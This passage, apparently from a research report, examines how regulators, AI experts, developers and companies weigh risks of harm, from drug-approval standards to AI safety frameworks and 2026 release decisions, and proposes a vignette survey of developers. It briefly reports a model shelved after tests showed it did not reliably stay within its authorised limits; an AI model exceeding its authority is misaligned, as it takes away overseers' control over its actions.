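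These findings don't show which assessors would have approved the drug. Two people who both rate its risk as 5 out of 7 can still disagree about whether patients should have it. Real assessors also discuss their conclusions with colleagues, which could cancel out individual differences or increase them. *Evaluating Quality of Decision-Making Processes in Medicines' Development, Regulatory Review*, a systematic review, notes that the study did not examine how organisations structure and communicate their decisions.

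### Asking regulators about trade-offs

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which oversees drug regulation across the EU, has tried more direct methods. During the swine flu pandemic, its senior administrators took part in a workshop on whether to approve a vaccine early or wait for more data. Beyer and colleagues report that the participants built a model of the deaths to expect from each option, including those that waiting could cause. The exercise was separate from the official decision, but it revealed differences in the administrators' attitudes to risk and helped to calm a tense debate.

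In a later EMA pilot, published in 2016, Douwe Postmus and colleagues collected preferences about treatments for advanced cancer from 98 regulators, 29 patients or carers and 12 healthcare professionals. The researchers used a short online questionnaire to ask participants which outcomes were more desirable, then checked the answers in face-to-face meetings.

Answers of this kind can put limits on a trade-off without anyone having to give an exact number. Suppose a regulator would rather raise the chance of surviving a year by 10 percentage points than cut the chance of severe side effects by 20 points. If every point of survival counts the same as any other, and likewise for side effects, she must value a point of survival at more than twice a point of side effects. A few more comparisons would narrow the range.

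Postmus and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire was easy to use and precise enough to show how preferences varied between individuals. Because only 29 patients or carers answered it, it was less suited to showing how patients differ from regulators. It measured how people value outcomes, so a researcher would need other questions to find out how they treat uncertainty about those outcomes.

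### Unequal blame for the two errors

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful or useless drug, or by rejecting or delaying a good one. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), complained that he could not find any case where a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

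When an approved drug injures people, doctors can often trace the injuries to the drug, and the victims can sue or testify. When a regulator delays a good drug, patients die of a disease they already had, and usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. The regulator therefore has reason to fear approving a harmful drug more than delaying a good one, even if the public cares equally about both groups of victims, and omission bias could add to the difference.

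This incentive can look like a cautious attitude to risk. A risk-neutral regulator deciding on a drug with the same figures as the toy release (+10 or −500) would accept up to about a 2% chance of harm. If she expects full blame for the harm but only a tenth of the blame for the lost benefit, her limit falls to 1/501, or about 0.2%, even though her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

Regulators can also face pressure to approve drugs faster when the patients waiting for them are organised and visible. In October 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency expanded early access over the following years. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter reported in 2002 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster for diseases with more media coverage and richer patient organisations. So regulators aren't always biased towards delay,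 and their caution may depend on which victims get public attention.

### What do approval standards imply?

Another approach is to infer from a regulator's standards how it weighs approving an ineffective drug against rejecting an effective one. Drug trials commonly allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. Under a stricter standard, fewer ineffective drugs pass, but more of the effective ones are rejected.

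In a 2019 paper, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat examined whether the FDA was too conservative or too aggressive in approving drugs. They used data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm from approving an ineffective drug and from rejecting an effective one, for 25 of the most lethal diseases. They then calculated the standard that would minimise the expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best standard gave an ineffective drug a 23.9% to 27.8% chance of approval. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the chance was only 1.2% to 1.5%. By their calculations, the usual limit of 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

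A simplified trial shows how a standard implies a weight. In this example, a new drug has an even chance of working, and a trial with a 2.5% standard has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. The table shows what a regulator accepts when a drug only just passes.

| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Chance that a drug that just passes works | Implied cost of wrongly approving (wrongly rejecting = 1) |
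|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 86% | 5.9 |
| 2.5% | 75% | 3.0 |
| 25% | 4% | 0.05 |

The last column uses the same formula as the limits on acceptable harm, (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that the drug doesn't work. At the usual standard, a regulator who considers a borderline result just good enough accepts a 25% chance that the drug doesn't work, so she treats approving a useless drug as three times as bad as rejecting a useful one.

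Approving a drug with a 4% chance of working makes sense only if rejecting an effective drug is about 20 times as bad as giving patients a useless one. That is more plausible for a disease that will soon kill them than for one they may live with for decades.

The 2.5% figure is a statistical convention that nobody derived from the costs of the two errors, and the FDA sometimes accepts weaker evidence for serious diseases with few treatments, so the figure is not a direct measure of the agency's attitude to risk. The best standard also depends on how companies respond. If a more lenient standard encouraged them to submit weaker drugs, the chance that a new drug works would fall below one half, and the regulator would have to become stricter again.

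### How much of this applies to AI?

General measures of risk attitude did not predict drug ratings or design decisions, and they probably won't predict decisions about deploying AI systems either, since different measures of risk attitude agree only weakly with each other. There is little reason to expect a developer's views on skydiving or lotteries to show how much danger she would accept from an AI system.

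AI evaluators who read the same test results would probably also disagree about how dangerous a model is, partly because of their own characteristics. The drug studies are too small to tell which characteristics would matter.

The analysis of approval standards implies that a company using the same pass mark for a medical system and an entertainment app would be giving the same relative weight to wrongly releasing and wrongly withholding each one, even though people could die if the medical system were wrongly withheld and nobody would die for lack of the app.

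A government evaluator who clears a dangerous AI system faces much the same blame as a drug regulator who approves a dangerous drug. A developer also fears blame for an accident, but unlike the regulator, she loses revenue by waiting and may lose customers to a rival. These losses push her towards releasing the system, so drug regulators' caution is a poor guide to her decisions.

Drug regulators also have better evidence than people who decide whether to deploy AI systems, and they can reverse their decisions more easily. A trial usually tests one drug for one disease against a control group, and a regulator can withdraw a drug that turns out to be harmful. People can use a general-purpose AI system in ways that nobody tested, and a developer who has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can't recall every copy.

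Isakov and colleagues could calculate a standard because statisticians know how often an ineffective drug will pass a trial of a given design. Nobody yet knows how often a dangerous AI system would pass a given set of safety tests. Without that figure, a researcher can't use a laboratory's pass mark to infer how the laboratory weighs a harmful release against a needless delay.

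## What is known about the risk attitudes of AI developers and evaluators?

No published study seems to have measured how AI developers or evaluators weigh a chance of serious harm to other people against the benefits of releasing a system. There is plenty of related evidence from surveys of AI professionals about how dangerous the technology is and how companies should limit the danger, and from companies' published safety policies and their decisions. But survey answers and company actions depend on beliefs and incentives as well as on attitudes to risk.

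### The closest attempts

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) describes the literature on identifying a person's or an organisation's tolerance for AI risk as limited. The paper suggests showing people hypothetical trade-offs between a model's accuracy and its errors, fitting a utility function to their answers, and calculating how risk-averse they are, but it does not work out the details. Different sets of gambles often give conflicting results about who is cautious, and this method would probably have the same problem. A utility function fitted to answers about everyday errors also may not predict people's attitudes to the risk of a disaster.

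*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) did study a relevant group, professional software developers at Microsoft. They reported their tolerance for risk and their enthusiasm for technology, and described where in their daily work they did or did not want AI. The researchers sorted these descriptions into five levels of AI autonomy and modelled what determined the level each developer accepted. However, a developer who lets an AI tool rewrite her code mainly risks a bug that she or a colleague will have to fix, and she might feel very differently about a product that could injure strangers.

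*Support for AI Development* (2024) reports that people who are more willing to take risks in general are more supportive of developing AI further. Respondents rated their willingness on the 0-to-10 question that Dohmen's team used, and said how strongly they agreed that they supported further development of AI. Each extra point of willingness was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement on average. People who are more willing to take risks may tolerate more danger from AI, but they may also expect less danger or more benefit. Supporting AI development in general is also very different from approving the release of a system with a known flaw.

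Researchers have measured risk attitudes more directly in AI models than in the people who build them. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) gave models tasks such as steering a drone and choosing how to treat patients, then estimated how strongly each model responded to rising risk and how cautious or bold its choices were. A similar study of developers would be possible, but a model's results can't replace it, because a model learns from the writing and feedback of many people besides its developers.

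### How dangerous do experts think AI is?

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts answered once assuming that nobody would add new safeguards, and again assuming that companies and governments would take cost-effective precautions.

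| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5), no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With precautions, it was still above 10% for five of them and at least 5% for all 24.

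These are beliefs about AI, and they do not show how much risk the experts would accept. An expert who expects a 12% chance of catastrophe even with precautions might accept that chance in return for the benefits of AI, or might insist on 0.01%. Saeri and colleagues observe that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance over five years as intolerable, but they took that standard from other fields and did not ask the panel what level of risk its members would tolerate.

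Risk attitudes would matter when someone had to choose which danger to reduce first. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same average severity score, but the estimated chance of catastrophe is higher for dangerous capabilities. Someone who cared only about the average score would have no preference, while someone who gave extra weight to the worst case would start with dangerous capabilities. But a risk-neutral person who counted deaths would start there too. The five-point scale puts "catastrophic" only two steps above "substantial", which covers 1 to 99 casualties, so the average score hardly reflects how much worse a catastrophe would be.

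The experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth for severity. The two rankings partly reflect different people, because everyone chose their top concerns but only those with relevant expertise rated each risk's severity. The difference may also arise because some experts worry more about familiar harms than about remote disasters.

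Experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, which would make their risk attitudes hard to detect in practice. In the toy release, squaring probabilities had about the same effect as doubling the chance of harm. If one evaluator puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and another at 20%, the first could be much more risk-averse and still be the one who approves the release.

The panel's estimates may also be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and they rated only risks in their own areas, which they may be especially worried about. Saeri and colleagues mention that forecasters in earlier tournaments estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of catastrophe by 2030, although those catastrophes were much worse (in one tournament, 800 million people had to die for an event to count).

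Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about P(doom), slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts this probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Estimates this extreme reveal little about attitudes to risk. Someone who thinks the chance is zero can support rapid development without believing they are accepting any risk, while someone who puts it at 99% would probably object even if they were very risk-seeking. Risk attitudes should make the most difference among people whose estimates fall in between.

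Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, about two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs. One group saw future AI systems as tools that people can control, and the other saw them as agents that people may fail to control. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. Learning about these ideas may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to look them up.

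Field also asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the survey as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. This question comes closer to measuring an attitude, because respondents had to say what to do about the risk. Among industry respondents, 36% wanted AGI as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics. Three quarters of the safety researchers preferred to build it "eventually, but not soon".

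However, these groups were tiny. The industry percentages are consistent with a group of 14, so 36% is probably five people, and three quarters of the safety researchers is at most six. People who wanted AGI soon also agreed more strongly that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 for people who never wanted AGI. Someone who believes this can want AGI soon without being willing to take big risks.

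### What worries AI researchers?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had recently written papers on AI, and compares their answers with those from surveys of the British public.

| View | AI researchers | UK public |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks, or the two balance | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
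| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | under 1% | 36% |

AI researchers and the other group mostly agreed about the harms, and both most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about the benefits. That difference doesn't by itself show that AI researchers tolerate more risk, because a person will accept a higher chance of harm for a larger benefit even if her attitude to risk stays the same. If the risk-neutral developer in the toy release came to think the benefit was four times as large, her limit would rise from about 2% to about 7.4%.

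In an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, about 41% saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Attitudes to risk would matter most in this group, because its members have to weigh the risks against the benefits. A person who sees large benefits and little danger can approve most releases whatever her attitude to risk. Bao and colleagues did not ask the scientists how much risk they would accept for a given benefit.

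O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse and 9% misinformation. This seems odd given a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which half of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. A 5% chance of extinction amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths should have named extinction.

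If both surveys are accurate, many AI researchers may give unlikely disasters less weight than their probability warrants. But there are simpler explanations, since the surveys reached different people and a question about worries may bring to mind problems that already exist. The 5% figure may also partly reflect how the question was worded. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an existential threat. If other sceptics also declined, the respondents would have been more worried than the field as a whole.

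Neither survey provides much evidence about people who decide whether to release AI systems. In the O'Donovan survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the 4,260 people in the analysis were about 4% of those invited.

### How would experts set a limit?

In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 77% of 475 AAAI members put designing AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly. Cautious and bold researchers could both agree with this, because they would differ on what counts as acceptable.

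Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked more specific questions in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Their project, a collaboration between the OECD and researchers in Oxford and elsewhere, collected the views of 166 experts on 98 statements in autumn 2024. Several statements were about risk thresholds. The experts answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

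| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Base them on limits from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Base them on the risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
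| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

The experts had much stronger views about who should choose the limit than about how to justify it. They strongly opposed leaving the choice to AI companies, and most agreed that companies might play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). This is a judgment about incentives, so an expert could think that a company's staff have the right attitude to risk and still not trust them to set a limit when they profit from a high one.

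The experts gave some support to three ways of justifying a threshold, which could produce very different limits. A cost-benefit analysis allows more risk when the benefits are larger, while a limit borrowed from aviation might not. The three methods got nearly equal scores, which may mean that the experts had no clear favourite or wanted to combine several methods.

One item comes fairly close to a cautious attitude. The experts supported (0.90) a rule that companies should further reduce risks that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company stops adding safeguards once the next one costs more than the harm it prevents. This rule requires it to continue well past that point. If a safeguard costs $3 million and prevents $2 million of expected harm, a company using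 ordinary analysis would reject it, but the rule would probably require it because $3 million is not grossly disproportionate to $2 million. People who favour the rule might be risk-averse, might think that harm to the public should count for more than a company's money, or might expect companies to exaggerate the cost of safeguards.

The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues agreed that there should be a level above which risks are unacceptable (1.25), but they weren't asked what probability of harm they would accept. Someone who would set the level at 10% and someone who would set it at one in a million could both agree strongly. On average, the experts were neutral (0.00) about whether a system that exceeds a risk threshold should be automatically barred from release, mainly because they thought current risk estimates were unreliable. This neutrality doesn't show that they were relaxed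 about risk, since a very cautious person might also refuse to rely on an estimate she doesn't trust.

Only about 22% of the participants who gave their sector worked in the private sector. They were less keen than the others to set limits on a model's capabilities according to the risk those capabilities would create (−0.08 against 0.70). Private-sector experts may be less cautious, but they may also know better how hard it is to estimate the probability that a capability will cause harm.

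### Which risks do developers fix?

The people in these surveys described what others should do, but Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, asked 35 developers at IBM about their own products. All of the products were AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks with some independence. Each developer ranked five relevant risks by how important they were to address and explained their ranking.

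The developers mostly considered how risks would affect the product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, 13 whether it would put off users, 12 how badly the agent could fail after launch, 11 whether it would break regulations, and 9 whether it mattered to clients or current business goals. Wider harms, such as lost jobs and breaches of users' privacy, came later. When asked what got in the way of reducing risks, 22 developers mentioned the engineering cost, and 15 said that some risks belonged to another team or were outside their responsibility. One called himself "the tech guy" and said that regulatory matters were "not really my concern".

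Ordinary incentives could produce these priorities even in a team that is not indifferent to danger. Suppose a safeguard costs a team 1 unit of value and cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would do 500 units of damage, of which the company would suffer 50. The safeguard prevents 0.01 × 500 = 5 units of expected damage to society as a whole, so the team should build it. But only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units of that damage would fall on the company, so a risk-neutral team that counts only the company's losses would not build it.

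A cautious attitude doesn't solve the problem. A team that squares its probabilities values the safeguard at

(0.99² − 0.98²) × 50 = 0.985

which is still slightly less than the cost. The team could be quite risk-averse about the company's money and still leave the public exposed.

Similarly, the Delphi experts rated users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for addressing them to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. They thought developers were somewhat vulnerable too, mainly to lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputation, which are the losses the IBM developers seemed to have in mind.

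A few of the interviews contain hints about risk attitudes. One developer said that if an agent's performance fell below 80%, it would be "actively harming your system rather than helping". If this means that the agent must complete at least 80% of its tasks correctly, the developer accepts failure up to 20% of the time. By the formula (1 − p)/p, with p = 0.2, the developer then considers a failure four times as bad as a success is good. The developer is weighing benefit against harm, although the harm is to a computer system.

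Another developer gave priority to leaks of confidential data because nobody yet fully understood how to prevent them. This resembles ambiguity aversion, but it could also be sensible, because a risk that nobody knows how to prevent is probably still large.

These developers may be more careful than most. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on reducing the risks of their agents, and all the participants came from one company with an internal AI ethics board.

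### What do companies say they will accept?

A company could settle much of the uncertainty about its attitude to risk by publishing the highest risk it is willing to take. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria. Among other things, they looked for a risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm.

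Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. The frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a method for measuring them. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The frameworks usually contain capability thresholds. A company says that once a model can do something dangerous, certain safeguards must be in place before the company goes further. Such a rule implies an acceptable level of risk, but outsiders can't work out that level without much more information.

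Under a hypothetical rule, a company may sell a model that can help beginners make a dangerous pathogen only if its safeguards stop 99% of misuse attempts. If there are 1,000 attempts a year, about 10 will get past the safeguards. If each of those has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the annual risk of disaster is about 1%. If each has a 1 in 10 chance, the annual risk is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A very cautious company and a reckless one could therefore agree to the same rule if they had different beliefs about how likely these attempts are to cause a disaster.

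Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. A company might allow itself to release a dangerous model when a rival has already released a similar one, because its own release adds little to the danger. This can be reasonable for each company, but Stelling and colleagues warn that it could weaken standards across the industry. Such a relative limit does not show how much total risk the company would accept.

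Companies may have left out these numbers for reasons other than a willingness to take large risks. The experts in the threshold survey thought that reliable methods for estimating AI risks were lacking (1.23), and a company that can't estimate a probability may see little point in promising to keep it below 1 in 10,000. Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework.

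It is unclear whose risk attitude a framework would express. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. A framework could therefore sound cautious while leaving the decision to a bold chief executive, or the reverse.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do. They judged the frameworks against an ideal that some of them had helped to design. Frameworks also change, and Anthropic's top score is for a version of its policy that the company rewrote in February 2026.

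### What do the decisions of 2026 reveal?

Since companies don't state their limits, an observer might try to infer them from what the companies do. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Three events in 2026 look informative.

Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic's rewritten policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

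Anthropic may have become more willing to take risks, but its limit could also have risen without any change in attitude. Suppose that a rival is close behind the risk-neutral developer in the toy release, and that she would lose 10 units of value by holding back. Going ahead is then 20 units better than waiting if all goes well and 490 units worse if it does not, so her limit rises from about 2% to 20/510, or about 3.9%. The lost value might be profit or influence over how safely the whole industry develops.

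A change in beliefs about rivals could also explain the decision. Suppose Anthropic thinks its competitors would create a 5% chance of disaster if it paused. If it continued, its own models would add 0.5 percentage points, but its safety research and example would reduce the risk from competitors by 0.6 points. The total would fall to 4.9%, so a company that cared only about the overall chance of disaster would continue whether it was risk-neutral or risk-averse.

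A company that counted harm it caused as twice as bad as harm it allowed would pause, because it would count the danger it added as 1.0 points and the danger it prevented as 0.6. Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge might therefore be evidence of how it views causing harm, but only if it really held beliefs like these. The argument is also convenient for a company that makes money by continuing. Haisley and Weber's participants interpreted ambiguous odds in their own favour when they stood to gain, and the effect of one company's pause on its rivals is very ambiguous.

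In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Unlike a company's decision, each signature reflects one person's choice, but people may sign for different reasons. A signer may think AI development is more dangerous than her colleagues do, or she may agree with them about the danger but be less willing to accept it. She may also be content with her own company's level of risk but want all companies to slow down together, so that none is put at a disadvantage.

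A missing signature is even harder to interpret. An employee might not sign because she is comfortable with the risk from AI, dislikes the wording, or fears for her job. If she fears for her job, being risk-averse would make her less likely to sign. Counting signatures could then make the most cautious employees appear the most willing to take risks.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

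OpenAI may have held the model back out of caution, but there are other possible explanations. The test results gave OpenAI new evidence, and even a company that tolerates a lot of risk will hold back a model if the evidence is bad enough. Incentives could also have favored holding it back, because a model that exceeds its authority could expose the company to lawsuits and new regulation, and could drive away business customers. OpenAI may have wanted time to fix the problem and release a better product, which a risk-neutral company would do if the improvement was worth more than the delay.

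The sequence of events reveals a little more than the final decision. If OpenAI sincerely planned to release the model and then shelved it because of the test results, its estimate of the risk must have risen from below its limit to above it. If the estimate rose from 1% to 5%, OpenAI's limit for that release was between 1% and 5%, provided that the expected benefits and the severity of the harm had not changed. If the estimate rose from 0.01% to 0.1%, OpenAI was far more cautious. An outsider who knows only that the company changed its mind can't tell how cautious it was.

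These decisions are also a poor basis for ranking the two companies, because OpenAI responded to bad results from one model, while Anthropic changed a general rule for its future conduct. Anthropic might have shelved the same model after the same tests, and OpenAI might also refuse to pause while a rival was close behind.

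## How could a study measure these attitudes well?

Outsiders can't tell how cautious OpenAI was when it shelved its model, because they don't know how likely the company thought harm was. A study could avoid this problem by asking developers and evaluators for their own estimates of danger, then having them decide whether to approve hypothetical releases, each with a stated probability of harm. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI professionals, but its parts are all established methods.

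### Beliefs first

A survey of US national security experts comes close to recording beliefs about risk and tolerance for it separately. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, set out to capture their views on timelines, thresholds and the chance of losing control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives the main results. Of the respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (at least 10 million deaths) by 2050, and 61% put the probability of catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI.

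That second figure still mixes pessimistic people with very cautious ones. The 61% includes someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe and would tolerate 5%, as well as someone who expects 0.01% and would tolerate 0.001%. A study of developers should therefore publish both numbers and measure tolerance with many cases instead of one question.

In the first part of the proposed study, respondents would estimate the chance that each of several types of AI system causes a stated harm within a year. They would choose from a list of probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million, because few people can produce such small numbers unaided. The harm needs an exact definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the cut-off of 10% of the world's population, partly because some expected earlier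 disasters to lead to protective rules. With a cut-off that high, two people who expect similar trouble from AI can still give very different estimates.

Respondents give their estimates first because they may skew them once they know the benefits of a release. But thinking about accidents for ten minutes could make them more cautious in the second part. The researcher can check for this effect by having a random quarter of respondents give their estimates last.

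### The cases

Each respondent would then read descriptions of twelve proposed releases of a medical AI system and decide whether to approve each one. Social scientists call these descriptions factorial vignettes because they combine several features and vary each one independently.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 1 in 10,000; 1 in 1,000; 1 in 100; 1 in 10; certain |
| Deaths in an accident | 1; 10; 100; 1,000 |
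| Deaths the system prevents | 5; 20; 100 |
| Who would die | patients who agreed to its use; other people |
| What needs a signature | the release; a delay |

These values make 240 combinations, far too many for one person to judge. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) divided 144 descriptions of job applicants into 18 sets of eight, keeping the features as independent as possible, and gave each recruiter one set at random. The 240 releases could be divided into 20 sets of twelve in the same way.

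One case might read:

> A medical AI system is ready. Hospitals will start using it on Monday only if you sign the release order. Otherwise they will wait a year. During that year the system would prevent exactly 20 deaths. There is also a 1 in 100 chance that a hidden flaw would kill exactly 100 patients who agreed to its use and would otherwise have lived. If there is no flaw, the system will kill nobody. No rival offers a similar system, and your company earns the same whatever you decide.

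A second case changes only who has to act:

> Hospitals will start using a medical AI system on Monday unless you sign an order to delay it for a year. During that year, the system would prevent exactly 20 deaths. There is also a 1 in 100 chance that a hidden flaw would kill exactly 100 patients who agreed to its use and would otherwise have lived. If there is no flaw, the system will kill nobody. No rival offers a similar system, and your company earns the same whatever you decide.

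In both cases the release prevents 20 deaths and causes one on average. A respondent who lets the second release go ahead but would not sign the first treats harm from her own act as worse than harm she allows. The two answer options should state what happens ("sign, and hospitals start using the system"), since some people tend to say yes to any question. The question includes the word "exactly" because readers may otherwise take 100 deaths to mean at least 100.

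People who see both wordings may guess what the researcher is testing. So half the respondents would get the release wording in their first six cases and the delay wording in their last six, and the other half would get the reverse. The researcher could then compare the two groups on the first six cases alone, when each respondent has seen only one wording.

A researcher would learn little from some combinations because almost everyone would give the same answer. For example, almost everyone would refuse to kill 1,000 people for certain in order to save five. The researcher could find these cases by running a pilot with ordinary software engineers, then replace most of them before surveying the few people she wants to study.

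### Turning choices into numbers

A logistic model describes how each feature changes the odds of deploying, which are the chance that a respondent deploys divided by the chance that she doesn't:

ln(odds) = a + b₁·ln(probability) + b₂·ln(deaths) + b₃·ln(deaths prevented) + b₄·action + b₅·others + b₆·certain

Here ln is the natural logarithm. "Action" is 1 if releasing the system requires a signature and 0 if delaying it requires one. "Others" is 1 if the victims never agreed to the system's use, and "certain" is 1 if the accident is sure to happen.

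Suppose b₁ is −1 and b₄ is −0.69. Doubling the probability of harm adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to ln(probability), so it lowers ln(odds) by 0.69. Having to sign the release also lowers ln(odds) by 0.69, so this wording has the same effect as doubling the probability of harm. Either change halves the odds of deploying, so if 60% of people would have deployed without it, about 43% would with it.

The wording coefficient means little without the probability coefficient. The general conversion is

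equivalent change in probability = e^(b₄/b₁)

If respondents hardly react to probabilities, so that b₁ is only −0.5, the same −0.69 is equivalent to multiplying the chance of harm by four.

People who multiply deaths by their probability will have equal values of b₁ and b₂. If b₁ is −1 and b₂ is −1.2, the person shows catastrophe aversion, because a tenfold increase in deaths counts as much to them as a roughly 16-fold increase in probability.

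The "certain" coefficient, b₆, helps to distinguish the developer who squares her probabilities from the risk-neutral developer who counts harm double. Only the second still doubles a harm that is certain, so if b₁ is −1, b₆ would be about +0.69 for the first and zero for the second. A special dread of sure losses would lower b₆, so a value of zero could also mean that this dread has offset the effect of squaring probabilities.

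The model also gives a respondent's acceptable risk for any particular release, which is the probability at which she is equally likely to deploy or hold back. If b₁ is −1 and everything except the probability term adds up to −4.6, she reaches that point when ln(probability) is −4.6, which is a chance of about 1%.

One person's twelve answers are not independent, so the model should give each respondent their own starting point, a. People who refuse every case with any chance of a death have no finite limit, and the researcher should report their number separately. The researcher should also register the analysis in advance, because a study with this many features will otherwise produce some apparent effect by chance.

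### Finding people who are free to answer

Few people help decide whether to release a frontier model, but many more work close to those decisions. On 28 July 2026, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The list had 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Fewer people may be willing to complete a survey like this, since it might take forty minutes and signing a letter takes one.

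Response rates vary widely. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, sent its *New Survey* to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, and 51 (55.4%) answered. Only 16% of the employers whom Forster and Neugebauer approached completed their survey. At those rates, inviting 1,134 people would produce about 630 or about 180 respondents. Recruiting through the letter itself would be a mistake, because people who want to slow AI down probably differ from their colleagues in both their beliefs and their tolerance for risk.

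Trying to reach these decision-makers through their companies is unlikely to work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI returned a questionnaire for a July 2025 safety index, but Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not.

Individual employees have their own reasons to be wary of taking part. The Information reports that until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The EU AI Act and a California law now protect whistleblowers at AI companies, but employees can't assume that these protections cover answering an outside researcher's questionnaire.

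Invented cases solve much of the confidentiality problem, because a respondent can say what she would do about a fictional hospital system without revealing anything about her employer's models, tests or plans. For the same reason, the first part of the survey should ask about general types of system and never about her company's own products.

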